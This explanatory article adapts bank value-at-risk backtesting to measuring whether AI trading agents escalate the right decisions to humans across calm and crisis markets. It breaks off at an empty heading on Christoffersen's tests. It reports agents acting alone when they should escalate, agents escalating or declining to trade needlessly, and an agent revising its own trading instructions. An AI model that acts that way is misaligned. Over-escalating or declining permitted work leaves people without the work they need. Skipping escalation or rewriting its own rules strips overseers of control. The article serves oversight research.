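# Backtesting when AI agents escalate to humans across changing market regimes

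## Escalation, value-at-risk exceptions and market regimes

Backtesting means checking a forecasting method against what later happened. Banks have backtested value-at-risk models, which forecast how much a portfolio could lose in a day, since the 1990s. They count the days on which the loss exceeded the forecast, and too many such days suggest that the model understates the risk. AI agents that make financial decisions raise a similar problem. An agent can carry out a decision itself or escalate it to a human, and a bank using one needs to know whether it escalates the right decisions and still does so when a calm market turns into a panic.

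### Acting alone or handing over

An AI agent here is a system built on a large language model that takes actions, such as placing an order or approving a payment, as well as answering questions. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026), a review of how banks use AI, describes a move from models that produce information to models that make a sequence of decisions within set limits. It recommends giving an agent more authority only where people can verify and reverse its decisions and the possible damage is bounded.

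Escalation happens when the agent hands a decision to a human instead of carrying it out. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) models this choice with a threshold. The agent estimates the probability that its prediction is right, escalates if that probability is below the threshold, and otherwise acts. An agent makes this choice even when nobody has set up an escalation procedure, because it places each order without asking a human first. Some systems make the step explicit. Under the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), an agent with weak or conflicting evidence declares that it abstains and gives a category of reason, and the software opens a case for the appropriate person.

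A missed escalation is a decision that the agent carried out but should have sent to a human, and a needless escalation is one that it sent to a human but should have handled itself. Whether the agent should have escalated depends on the information available at the time, not on the outcome. For example, it should have escalated a trade with a 5% chance of a ruinous loss even if no loss occurred, and it should have handled a trade with a 0.1% chance itself even if the loss did occur.

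### When a human review is worth its cost

The two errors rarely cost the same, and their relative cost settles where the threshold should lie. Let c_w be the cost of a wrong action, c_l the cost of a human review, and p the probability that the agent is right. Escalating costs c_l whatever happens. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right and c_w if it is wrong, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × c_w. The agent should escalate when the review is cheaper:

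c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, which rearranges to p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. If a wrong action costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%. If it costs a hundred times as much, the threshold is 99%.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that no other threshold gives a lower expected cost, provided that the agent's probabilities are calibrated. This means that they match observed frequencies, so that about 99 in 100 of the decisions to which the agent assigns a 99% chance of being right turn out right. They also prove that a constant bias in the probabilities works like a shift in the threshold. If the threshold is 99% and the agent overstates its chances by two percentage points, it will act alone on decisions where its true chance of being right is only 97%. Each of those decisions has an expected cost equal to three reviews, while escalating would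 have cost one. Bias in the other direction does less harm, because a needless escalation wastes at most the cost of one review.

The rule gives the threshold an agent should apply, but language models differ widely in the threshold they actually apply. The rule also assumes that costs are fixed and known in advance and that the human's answer is correct, and these assumptions can fail in markets. In a crisis, a wrong trade may cost four times as much while a review costs the same, which would raise the threshold from 99% to 99.75%. If nobody updated the threshold, even an agent with perfectly calibrated probabilities would act alone too often. Human review does not guarantee a good outcome either. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in companies, argues against judging a system by how often it defers, because that rate does not show what happens to the deferred cases. Its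 method therefore measures the reliability of the agent and the reviewer together.

### Value-at-risk and its exceptions

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio is forecast to exceed with only a stated small probability. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international standards for banks, describes VaR in *Market risk terminology* as the "worst expected loss" over a given period at a given confidence level. The phrase can mislead because VaR is not a maximum, and losses may far exceed it.

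Suppose a $10 million share portfolio typically moves by 1% a day (a standard deviation of $100,000). If the daily changes follow a normal distribution, a loss of more than 2.33 standard deviations occurs on 1% of days, so the one-day 99% VaR is about $233,000. A day with a larger loss is an exception, and the exception rate is the number of exceptions divided by the number of days tested. Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, an accurate model should produce two or three exceptions.

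If the typical daily move doubles to 2% while the portfolio stays the same and the model still assumes 1%, the probability of a loss above $233,000 rises to about 12%. A year of such days would bring around 30 exceptions.

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* turns this count into a rule for banks that use their own risk models, with coloured zones that set how much extra capital a bank must hold. The bank counts exceptions against two versions of the daily result and uses the higher count. The actual result includes trades made during the day, while the hypothetical result revalues the previous evening's positions at the new prices. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains that a VaR forecast concerns a fixed portfolio, so if traders buy and sell during the day, the final loss reflects their decisions as well as the quality of the forecast.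 That distinction will matter for an agent because the backtest is meant to test its decisions.

### Calm and turbulent regimes

A market regime is a period in which volatility, correlations and liquidity behave in a roughly stable way. Volatility is the size of typical price moves, correlation is the tendency of prices to move together, and liquidity is the ease of trading without shifting the price. *Regime Changes and Financial Markets* (Ang and Timmermann, 2011) reviews models in which a market switches abruptly between regimes and then tends to stay in the new one. This persistence distinguishes a regime from a jump, which is over almost at once. The simplest version has two states, each with its own average return and volatility, and a fixed probability of remaining in the current state from one day to the next. If a calm state has a 99% chance of continuing each day, it lasts 100 trading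 days on average.

Markets were exceptionally calm in 2017. *The Volatility Paradox* (2017), from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, put the annualised volatility of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, at 6.47% in May, a level with few precedents in 90 years. This is equivalent to a typical daily move of about 0.4%. The VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for the next 30 days, fell to 9.75 in early June, and correlations between sectors of the share market had dropped. The investment consultancy Callan counted only eight days that year on which the S&P 500 moved by 1% or more. Such calm tends to last. *The Low Volatility Puzzle* (2017), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reported that low volatility has historically predicted slightly higher but still low volatility a year later.

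March 2020 was the opposite. As the Covid-19 pandemic spread, the S&P 500 lost 12% on 16 March alone and the VIX reached 83, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Holistic Review of the March Market Turmoil* (2020). A 12% fall is about thirty times the typical daily move of spring 2017. Correlations changed too. Government bonds usually gain when shares fall, so investors hold them as protection, but in mid-March both fell as investors sold whatever they could for cash. Liquidity collapsed even in US government bonds, where the volume on offer near the current price for ten-year bonds fell to 93% below its February average.

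The Office of Financial Research warned that falling volatility lowers a portfolio's VaR, so traders can take larger positions without breaching their limits. An agent that estimates risk from recent prices would have the same problem. After a quiet year, more of its decisions would appear to clear the 99% threshold.

A single pooled exception rate can hide a failure. Suppose a VaR model has one exception in 230 calm days and three in 20 turbulent ones. The rate for the year is 1.6%, which looks tolerable, but the rate for the turbulent days is 15%. A regime-conditional test would reveal this because it computes a separate result for each regime, but it can't reveal such a failure if the data cover only good times. *CLQT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that manage portfolios, covered a year in which a fund tracking the S&P 500 rose 27%, and the versions with the best raw returns had taken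 the most risk.

Regimes are harder to tell apart than these two examples make it seem. Ang and Timmermann note that researchers often set the number of regimes at two because the statistical tests for the right number are difficult to run. Some regimes recur, as recessions do, while others follow from a change in law or technology and never return. People often recognise a regime only in hindsight, so an agent deciding on the day may not know which regime it is in.

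### A hedging agent on a trading desk

A bank's trading desk might use an agent to make one hedging decision each trading day, 250 a year. Hedging means taking a position that should gain when the desk's other holdings lose, such as selling contracts on a share index against a portfolio of shares. The desk sets a limit on its daily loss, and the agent counts as wrong when the loss exceeds it. Being wrong costs a hundred times as much as having a trader review the decision, so the cost rule gives a threshold of 99%. The agent should therefore act alone only when the chance of a loss above the limit is at most 1%.

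By analogy with VaR, an exception is a decision that the agent carried out alone and whose loss exceeded the agreed limit. The exception rate is the number of exceptions divided by the number of decisions that the agent carried out alone. If the agent acts alone on 200 days, escalates on 50 and estimates its risks correctly, the desk should expect no more than two exceptions. Ten would be strong evidence that the agent was failing to escalate decisions that it should have.

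But the analogy is loose, most seriously because an agent chooses which of its decisions are scored. Each decision it escalates drops out of the count, whereas a VaR model issues a forecast every day and every forecast is scored. The Basel rule even counts a day as an exception if the bank cannot produce the forecast or the result, so a bank cannot reduce its exceptions by omitting forecasts. An agent that escalated all 250 decisions would have no exceptions, but it would be useless. One that escalated nearly everything in a crisis might be behaving well, but it would leave almost no decisions to test in the regime that matters most. The exception rate therefore has to be read alongside the escalation rate.

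The 1% also works differently in the two cases, because a VaR model fixes the probability at 1% and changes the loss threshold from day to day, while the hedging agent has a fixed loss limit and a changing probability of exceeding it. Suppose the chance of breaching the limit is 0.2% on 150 of the agent's 200 solo decisions and 1% on the other 50. The expected number of exceptions is then 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, rather than the two expected if the chance were 1% on every decision. So a year without exceptions does not show that the agent is too cautious, and a single exception does not show that it missed an escalation.

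When a trader takes over a decision from the agent, the bank sees the result of what the trader did, but not what the agent's proposal would have produced. It can estimate this shadow outcome by repricing the agent's proposed hedge at the next day's prices, much as the Basel test reprices the previous evening's portfolio. This is a fair approximation for a small trade in a liquid market, but in March 2020 the agent might not have been able to trade at those prices.

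### What researchers have tested so far

A handful of searches of preprints and the web in December 2026 found no published VaR-style backtest of an agent's escalations across market regimes, though they could have missed a paper, and banks may run such tests privately. Two papers each cover part of such a test. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026) applies the standard VaR backtests to models of share returns and proposes a VaR that depends on the current regime, but involves no agent. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) lets a language model abstain and counts how often its error rate exceeds a certified limit after the data shift, which is similar to counting VaR exceptions.

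The closest work in trading is a company's study of its own product. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,627 positions that four cryptocurrency agents closed between February and August 2026, most of them simulated against live prices. Each position declared a stop, the price at which the agent would cut its loss, and 97.5% of the total loss stayed within those stops. A loss beyond the stop resembles a value-at-risk exception. The paper also labels market regimes without using hindsight, but it tests whether agents kept to their rules, not whether they escalated the right decisions to people.

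Other work separates results by regime but does not test escalation. In *Multi-Dimensional Behavioral Evaluation of Agentic Stock Prediction Systems* (2026), language models graded the behaviour of a stock-prediction system, and its grade for risk calibration fell from 3.4 in low volatility to 2.1 in high volatility. This gives some reason to expect poor risk calibration in a crisis, though a language model's grade is weaker evidence than a comparison of stated probabilities with actual losses. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026), a critical review of backtests in this field, cautions that a long test period does not by itself test a system across different regimes.

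*AllPath* (2026) describes a live trading agent that revised its own trading instructions. If the account fell too far below its peak, a circuit breaker would again require a human to approve those revisions. The breaker never tripped, so the record contains no hand-over to evaluate.

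## Counting exceptions: the Basel test applied to an agent

The Basel backtest counts the exceptions to a bank's one-day 99% VaR over the latest 250 trading days, and the total puts the bank's model in a green, amber or red zone. The Basel Committee sets a multiplier for each total, and this multiplier scales the capital the bank must hold against trading losses.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance that an accurate model has this many or fewer |
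|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | 89.22% (at four) |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 95.88% |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | 98.63% |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 99.60% |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | 99.89% |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 99.97% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 99.99% (at ten) |

In the green zone the supervisor normally does nothing. In the amber zone it raises the multiplier, and in the red zone the increase is automatic, or the supervisor may forbid the bank to use the model. The zones date from the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), where the multipliers ran from 3 to 4. Under that framework, the capital requirement of a bank in the amber zone goes up unless the bank can demonstrate that its model is sound.

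The Committee chose the increases to bring a faulty model roughly back to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the forecast covers only 98% of days. If results follow a normal distribution, the loss at the 99% level is about 1.14 times the loss at the 98% level, which is close to the increase of about 13% from 1.50 to 1.70.

### Where the zones come from

The boundaries follow from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when every day carries the same chance of an exception and the days are independent. For an accurate model that chance is 1%, so the probability of exactly x exceptions in 250 days is

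Pr(x) = C(250, x) × 0.01^x × 0.99^(250 − x),

where C(250, x) is the number of ways of choosing x days out of 250. The probability of no exceptions is 0.99^250, or 8.1%. One exception has a probability of 20.5%, two 25.7%, three 21.5% and four 13.4%. Together these make up the 89.22% in the table. The amber zone begins at the first count where the running total reaches 95%, which is five, and the red zone begins where it reaches 99.99%, which is ten.

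According to the Basel Committee's guidance, a supervisor who rejected every model with five or more exceptions would reject 10.8% of accurate models. The supervisor would also accept 12.8% of models whose forecasts cover only 97% of days, which have three times as many exceptions as they should. Raising the cut-off to seven reduces the false rejections to 1.4% but accepts 37.5% of the 97% models. No single cut-off keeps both errors low, so the Committee used an amber zone in which the count alone does not determine whether a model is rejected.

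Under a normal distribution, 97% coverage corresponds to a loss of 1.88 standard deviations and 99% coverage to 2.33, so a model with 97% coverage understates the 99% VaR by about a fifth.

Individual trading desks face a looser limit. A desk must stop using its own model for capital purposes if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year against its 99% VaR, or more than 30 against its 97.5% VaR. The Committee's binomial table implies that a model with only 95% coverage, five times the permitted exception rate, would stay within the 12-exception limit in 51.8% of years. Even for an agent that works on one desk, the desk-level limit alone would miss many cases where exceptions are too frequent.

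### Kupiec's likelihood-ratio test

Another way to judge the count is to ask how much better the observed exception rate explains the data than the promised rate does. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed the test that banks most often use for this. Let n be the number of days, x the number of exceptions and f = x/n the observed exception rate. For a promised rate of 1%, the statistic is

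LR = 2 × [x × ln(f/0.01) + (n − x) × ln((1 − f)/0.99)].

If f is exactly 1%, both logarithms are zero and so is LR. LR grows as f moves away from 1% in either direction. In large samples, an accurate model produces an LR above 3.84 5% of the time, so 3.84 is the usual critical value.

With seven exceptions in 250 days, f is 0.028. The first term is 7 × ln(2.8) = 7.21 and the second is 243 × ln(0.972/0.99) = −4.46. Their sum is 2.75, and doubling it gives an LR of about 5.5. This exceeds 3.84, so the test rejects the model. With six exceptions, the LR would be 3.6 and the model would pass.

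The test is two-sided, so too few exceptions also count as evidence against a model. This makes some sense for a bank, because a VaR that losses never exceed is probably too high and ties up capital. But *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) points out that the formula breaks down at zero exceptions, because it then contains the logarithm of zero. Under the common convention that 0 × ln(0) is zero, 250 days without an exception give an LR of 5.0 and the model fails. An accurate model has an 8.1% chance of such a year and a 1.4% chance of seven or more exceptions, so this nominal 5% test would reject it about 9.5% of the time.

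The test also misses many bad models. Campbell reports Kupiec's estimate that the chance of detecting a model with 97% coverage is only 65% with one year of data and about 90% with two. Using simulations, Karimalis, Alexander and Cerezetti found in *Testing the test* (2016) that the chance of missing a faulty model rises substantially when extreme gains and losses are more common than under a normal distribution, as they are in most markets.

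A simulation by Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, bears more directly on changing regimes. Lopez generated returns whose volatility rose and fell, then tested a VaR model that had the right average volatility but never adjusted it. With 250 days of data, Kupiec's test rejected this model in only 21.4% of 1,000 simulations. A model can understate risk in turbulent periods and overstate it in calm ones, and still produce a reasonable total number of exceptions.

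### The hedging agent's first year

Suppose the hedging agent from the previous section acts alone on 200 days, with seven exceptions, and escalates on the other 50. Under the Basel guidance, the same 95% and 99.99% rules set the zones for sample sizes other than 250. For 200 decisions, the green zone still runs from zero to four exceptions, but amber covers five to eight and red begins at nine. Seven exceptions put the agent well into the amber zone. Kupiec's LR is 7.7, which is also a clear rejection. Both results suggest that the agent acted alone on decisions it should have escalated.

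Exception counts do not show why the exceptions occurred. The 1996 framework calls for banks to explain every exception and lists the possible causes, most of which have a counterpart for an agent. The agent may have received the wrong positions from the bank's systems or miscalculated a volatility. Its model may be too coarse for some instruments. The market may have moved more than anyone could reasonably have expected, or someone may have changed the position after the agent's decision. A bank would repair the data after a data fault, but it would need to change how the agent decides if the agent was overconfident.

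For an overconfident agent, the closest equivalent of a higher capital multiplier is a higher escalation threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju showed that a constant bias acts like a shift in the threshold, so the bank can in principle correct for it by moving the threshold back. If the agent overstates its chance of being right by half a percentage point, a threshold of 99.5% restores the intended 99%. But if it overstates by two points, even a stated 100% means a true 98%, and the bank can meet the 99% target only by escalating everything.

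The count also ignores the size of the losses. A loss one dollar over the limit counts the same as a loss of ten times the limit. Lopez proposed a score that gives each exception one point plus the square of the amount by which the loss exceeded the VaR. In the simulations, counting exceptions ranked the true model ahead of the constant-volatility model 41.3% of the time, while Lopez's score did so 56.1% of the time. A bank could score its agent the same way, which would matter most if the agent's few exceptions were very large.

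### Why a good agent should fall below 1%

The Basel count also works poorly for agents for a more basic reason. A 99% VaR model should have an exception rate of 1% over time, but an agent that escalates whenever its confidence is below 99% should average less than 1%, unless its confidence is exactly 99% on every decision it keeps.

In the earlier example, the agent makes 150 solo decisions with a 0.2% risk and 50 with a 1% risk. It has escalated everything it should, and the expected number of exceptions is 0.8. The chance of no exceptions in the year is about 45%. With the convention for zero, Kupiec's LR for no exceptions in 200 decisions is 4.0, which fails the two-sided test, so an agent that escalates correctly would fail almost every other year.

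More data makes this worse. Over five such years, the agent would make 1,000 solo decisions and expect four exceptions. Four exceptions in 1,000 give an LR of 4.7, so the test rejects again, and the chance of having four or fewer is about 63%. The test is correct to reject a 1% exception rate, but the agent was never meant to have that rate on its solo decisions.

So we should test the one-sided hypothesis that the exception rate is at most 1%. Only too many exceptions should count against the agent. The Basel zones already work this way, since a bank with no exceptions is in the green zone.

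A one-sided test can overlook missed escalations when an agent's usual risk is below the 1% ceiling. *Elicitability and backtesting* (2016) notes that a method can predict risk poorly and still give a correct upper bound, in which case a one-sided test should not reject it. Suppose that 10 of the 50 riskier decisions actually carried an 8% chance of a breach, so the agent should have escalated all ten. Its expected number of exceptions is now 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.5, a rate of 0.75%, which is still below the ceiling because the many safe decisions lower the average.

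The average outcome of the cases beyond a threshold does not show where the threshold lies, a problem that discrimination researchers call infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives the example of police who search any driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. If drivers in one group have either a 1% or a 75% chance, and drivers in another have either a 1% or a 50% chance, searches succeed 75% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second, even though the threshold is the same for both. Similarly, an agent's exception rate may fall because the agent has become more careful, or only because market conditions have made more of its decisions easy.

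### Comparing exceptions with the agent's own probabilities

The agent can supply a better benchmark than 1%. If it records its estimate of the risk before each decision, the expected number of exceptions is the sum of those estimates over the decisions it carried out alone. Writing r_i for the stated risk of decision i (one minus the stated probability of being right), and assuming independent decisions,

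expected exceptions = Σ r_i, with variance Σ r_i × (1 − r_i).

For the agent with 150 decisions at 0.2% and 50 at 1%, the stated probabilities sum to 0.8. If those estimates are right, the chance of three or more exceptions is about 4.7%, so three exceptions are suspicious, whereas four would still pass under the Basel zones. If the agent had stated 1% for the ten decisions that really carried 8%, this stricter test would detect the understatement in about 19% of years, which is poor but better than a test against the 1% ceiling would do.

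Banks already check loan models in this way. Each borrower has a stated probability of default, and the ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) require a one-sided test of whether those probabilities were too low. The test, called the Jeffreys test, uses only the stated probability, the number of borrowers and the number of defaults, and it works even when there are no defaults. Banks run it on the whole portfolio and on each rating grade, a group of borrowers with similar risk.

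Testing each grade matters because errors in different grades can cancel out. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 2,200 borrowers in three grades. The forecast and actual default rates are both 3.29% across the portfolio, but the riskiest grade fails the test because 12% of its borrowers defaulted against a forecast of 8.92%. The middle grade had fewer defaults than forecast. An agent could likewise get the total right while being too cautious about easy decisions and too confident about hard ones.

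The most important grade for escalation is the one just inside the threshold, such as solo decisions with a stated risk between 0.8% and 1%. If the agent is overconfident, decisions that belong with a human will collect there. The hedging agent makes only about 50 such decisions a year, so it needs five years to reach 250. The Basel error rates then apply almost directly, and a cut-off of five exceptions would still miss a true risk of 3% in 12.8% of cases. Five years will usually span more than one market regime, so a bank that wanted to test each regime separately would have to wait even longer.

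Counting exceptions can miss an agent that states a risk of 8% and acts alone anyway. If its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, the number of exceptions will match their sum. The bank can find this fault without statistics by searching the log for solo decisions with a stated risk above 1%.

### Counting needless escalations

The exception count does not penalize escalation, so an agent that escalates all 250 decisions lands in the green zone and passes every one-sided test. The test against stated probabilities does not catch this either, because an agent with no solo decisions has expected and actual exception counts of zero.

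Such excessive caution does occur. In *LiveOption* (2026), a benchmark in which language models trade options, one model declined to trade in 95.8% of sessions when it was not given the "Greeks", the standard measures of how an option's price responds to changes in the market. *LiveOption* recommends that reports on trading agents give the share of sessions without a trade alongside the distribution of losses. Declining to trade is not the same as escalating, but in both cases a record of small losses is misleading if the agent hardly ever acted.

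The escalation rate does not separate needless escalations from proper ones. An agent that escalates 20% of its decisions in a calm month may be escalating too often, even if it would be right to escalate 80% in a panic. So the bank needs a separate count of needless escalations. Some are visible in the log, because the agent stated a risk of 1% or less and escalated anyway. The others happen because the agent overstates its risks, and finding them means estimating the shadow outcomes of its proposals.

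Even with good estimates, evidence builds up slowly. Suppose the agent states a 5% risk for each of the 50 decisions it escalates in a year, when the true risk is 0.5%. The stated risks imply 2.5 breaches among the shadow outcomes, but there will probably be none. Since there would be a 7.7% chance of seeing none even if the 5% were correct, one year of data would not be enough to establish that the agent overstates the risk.

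The two errors can be compared on the cost scale from the previous section, where a review costs 1 and a wrong action costs 100. The well-behaved agent should have 0.8 exceptions on average and makes 50 escalations, so its expected cost is 80 + 50 = 130. The agent with ten missed escalations costs 150 + 50 = 200, and the agent that escalates everything costs 250. That last agent would rank first on exception count alone, but it has the highest cost. Because each exception adds 100, the actual cost will vary widely from year to year, and the bank would still need the separate counts to see what went wrong.

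### Many decisions on one day

The hedging agent makes one decision a day, but many agents would make hundreds. The extra decisions do not necessarily solve the shortage of data, even though 20 a day would give 5,000 observations a year. The 1996 framework's primary assumption is that each day's test is independent of the next, and decisions made on the same day are often far from independent. If an agent places 20 similar hedges on the same share index, one sharp move in the index can push them all over their limits.

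Suppose each of those 5,000 decisions has a 0.4% chance of a breach, so the expected number of exceptions is 20. If the decisions were independent, the count would have a standard deviation of about 4.5, and 40 exceptions would be almost impossible. Now suppose that all 20 decisions on a given day succeed or fail together. The expected number is still 20, but it now comes from an average of one bad day a year. Two or more bad days, and therefore at least 40 exceptions, would occur in about 26% of years. The sum of the stated probabilities is still the right benchmark, but the count can stray further from it by chance.

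Real decisions will fall between these extremes, and even weak correlation between them has a large effect. Casellina and colleagues consider 200 borrowers, each with a 5% chance of default. If defaults are independent, a model passes a test at the 95% level with up to 15 defaults. With a correlation of only 5% between the borrowers' financial health, the limit rises to 20, and if bad years also tend to follow bad years, it can reach 27. They also tested the models that 45 EU banks use for loans to small and medium-sized companies. The ordinary binomial test flagged 16.7% of the lending as having understated risks. Correcting for both kinds of correlation reduced this to about 3%.

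The simplest remedy for an agent is to add up the results of each day's solo decisions and compare the total loss with a daily limit. This returns the bank to 250 observations a year, and even those may not be independent, since exceptions tend to cluster in crises. The bank could instead test the decisions individually and raise the cut-off to allow for correlation. But correlations rise when markets fall together, so a cut-off based on a calm year would be too low for a crisis.

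### Actual and hypothetical results

A backtest also needs a definition of the loss. The Basel rule uses both the hypothetical loss, calculated on the previous evening's positions, and the actual loss, which includes the day's trading. Both exclude fees and commissions. The bank counts each kind of exception separately over the year and uses the larger total, so three actual and five hypothetical exceptions count as five.

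The Committee wanted both results because each can show something the other misses. The hypothetical result excludes the day's trading so that it doesn't affect the test of the forecast. But a desk that trades heavily during the day may run risks that a correct calculation on last night's positions misses, and only the actual result includes them. Excluding fees keeps steady customer income from hiding trading losses.

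For the hedging agent, the hypothetical result would be the outcome of its hedge if nobody had changed it before the next evening. Suppose the desk's loss limit is $200,000 and the agent's hedge is on course to lose $260,000, but a trader notices at noon and closes the position at a loss of $150,000. Only the hypothetical result is an exception, and it is the better evidence of whether the agent should have escalated that morning. The reverse can happen when a trader's interference turns a sound hedge into a large loss.

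The actual result measures how well the agent and its human supervisors perform together, which the bank also needs to know. If hypothetical exceptions far outnumber actual ones, the supervisors are regularly preventing large losses, and low actual losses do not justify giving the agent more authority.

This division works less well for an agent that trades all day. Trading during the day contaminates the test of a VaR model, but for such an agent it is the behaviour under test, and a frozen portfolio would leave out most of the agent's decisions. The bank would instead have to hold each decision fixed from the moment the agent made it, and remove only what other people did afterwards. The Basel rule also excludes commissions, but an agent that trades too often causes them, so the bank should at least record them separately.

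### When a figure is missing

The Basel rule counts a day with a missing forecast or result as an exception, even if the omission was unintentional. This is harsh, but prices are hardest to obtain when markets seize up, which is also when large losses are most likely.

An agent's record can have the same gaps. The agent may act without logging a probability, or hold a position that nobody can price the next day. Counting each of these solo decisions as an exception would give the bank a strong reason to keep complete records. If the agent neither places a hedge nor asks for help before the market closes, the desk stays exposed, and the bank should treat this as a solo decision to do nothing.

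The rule can't extend to escalated decisions, which never have a result for the agent's own proposal. Counting each missing result as an exception would penalize the agent for every escalation. The log therefore has to distinguish escalated decisions from those whose records are lost.

The penalty is also heavy relative to the number of real exceptions. A well-behaved agent would average 0.8 exceptions a year, but a logging fault affecting five of its 200 solo decisions would put it in the amber zone even if it had no large losses. For loan models, the ECB instead has banks leave customers without a valid rating out of the statistical test and report how many there were. A bank could combine the two approaches for an agent by counting exceptions with and without the missing cases. If the agent passes only when those cases are left out, the bank does not yet know whether the agent escalates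 properly.

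## The 2007–2009 crisis: exceptions that came in clusters

During the 2007–2009 financial crisis, large banks' trading losses exceeded their VaR forecasts on far more than 1% of days. The same banks had recorded almost no exceptions in the calm years before, so for most of them the total over the whole period looked about right. An agent could go wrong in the same way by escalating too often in a calm market and too rarely in a panic.

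### Five US banks before and during the crisis

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, compared the daily 99% VaR of five large US banks with their daily trading results, using data the banks had supplied to the Federal Reserve. The data start between 1999 and 2005 and run through the main events of the crisis, which the paper dates from June 2007, when the market for mortgage securities began to collapse. To keep the banks anonymous, the paper numbers them and withholds the exact end dates of the data.

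Over the whole period, all but one bank had exception rates statistically indistinguishable from 1%. The results are very different when the data are split at June 2007. For comparison, the last two columns show O'Brien and Szerszen's calculations from a GARCH model, whose forecasts follow recent volatility.

| Bank | Bank's own VaR, before the crisis | Bank's own VaR, in the crisis | GARCH VaR, before the crisis | GARCH VaR, in the crisis |
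|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 2.7% | – | 3.1% |

Before the crisis, the banks' average VaR was roughly twice what it needed to be, partly because the trading results included fees and interest, which offset losses, while the VaR covered only the positions. During the crisis, the VaR was too low. At Bank 2, the worst loss exceeded the forecast by about 38 times the bank's average VaR.

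The same pattern had appeared in an earlier crisis. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, note that a previous study of six large US banks between 1998 and 2000 also found cautious forecasts, with exceptions clustering after Russia's default in August 1998. They also looked at the years after the 2007–2009 crisis, when VaR at the banks in their own study was again too high. Evidence from outside the United States is more mixed. Tran and Tran, in *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, studied seven large international banks and found that all of them overstated their risk before and after the crisis. During the crisis, some still overstated their risk, while others had too many exceptions, which came in clusters.

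An agent with these banks' record would have wasted reviewers' time for years and then acted alone when it most needed them.

### Why the forecasts were slow

Three of the five banks used historical simulation, which revalues today's positions using each day's price changes from a past window and takes the VaR from the worst 1% of the results. The banks' windows averaged about three years, or 750 trading days, so the 99% VaR was roughly the eighth-worst result. When volatility jumps, each new extreme day moves the forecast up only one place in this ranking, so it takes about eight such days before the forecast is based entirely on the new conditions.

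O'Brien and Szerszen measured this slowness by separating fast from slow movements. In the crisis, swings lasting less than three months accounted for about 80% or more of the variation in the size of the banks' daily gains and losses, but at most 22% of the variation in their VaR forecasts, which took months to catch up.

A GARCH model reacts faster because it updates the variance (the square of volatility) every day:

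σ²(tomorrow) = b₀ + b₁ × σ²(today) + b₂ × ε²(today),

where σ² is the forecast variance and ε is the day's surprise, the difference between the actual and the expected result. Take b₀ = 0.02, b₁ = 0.9 and b₂ = 0.08 as an illustration, and start from a volatility of 1. A loss of four standard deviations raises the next day's variance to 0.02 + 0.9 + 0.08 × 16 = 2.2, and so the volatility, and with it the VaR, rises by almost half overnight.

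In the crisis, the GARCH forecasts had fewer exceptions than the banks' own VaR at four of the five banks, and little clustering. But their exception rates were still two to three times the expected 1%, and they overreacted to single large losses. With the same coefficients, a loss of ten standard deviations triples the forecast volatility, even if the next day is quiet. O'Brien and Szerszen found that for most of the banks, the GARCH forecasts were less correlated with the size of the next day's gain or loss than the bank's own VaR was. Unlike the bank, the GARCH model had no data on current positions, only on past results. An agent that estimated its risks with such a model would escalate promptly after a shock, but it would also make some needless escalations once the shock had passed.

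### How a total can hide a crisis

Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 decisions alone, 900 in a calm market and 100 in a crisis. It has four exceptions in the calm market and six in the crisis. The total is ten in 1,000, exactly the expected 1%, so Kupiec's LR is zero and the agent passes.

For the 100 crisis decisions alone, the exception rate is 6%, and

LR = 2 × [6 × ln(0.06/0.01) + 94 × ln(0.94/0.99)] = 2 × (10.75 − 4.87) ≈ 11.8,

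far above the critical value of 3.84. If each crisis decision had really carried a 1% risk, the chance of six or more exceptions would have been about 1 in 1,900. The calm rate of 0.44% gives an LR of 3.5, which passes.

The Swiss bank UBS came close to this case. The trade publication Risk.net reported in *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* (2007) that UBS had 16 exceptions to its 99% VaR in the third quarter of 2007, its first since 1998. An accurate model would average fewer than one per quarter. But over the roughly 2,190 trading days from January 1999 to September 2007, 16 exceptions is a rate of 0.7%. Kupiec's LR for that whole period is about 1.8, so the model would have passed.

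This mistake would not have happened under the Basel rule, which counts exceptions over only the last 250 days and puts 16 well into the red zone. A short window limits how many calm days can dilute a crisis. But the crisis exceptions drop out of the count after a year, even though the model may handle the next crisis no better.

The same report shows that a normal number of exceptions doesn't guarantee that a bank is safe either. Lehman Brothers had three exceptions to its 95% VaR that quarter, about as many as an accurate model would produce, and went bankrupt a year later.

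### Christoffersen's tests

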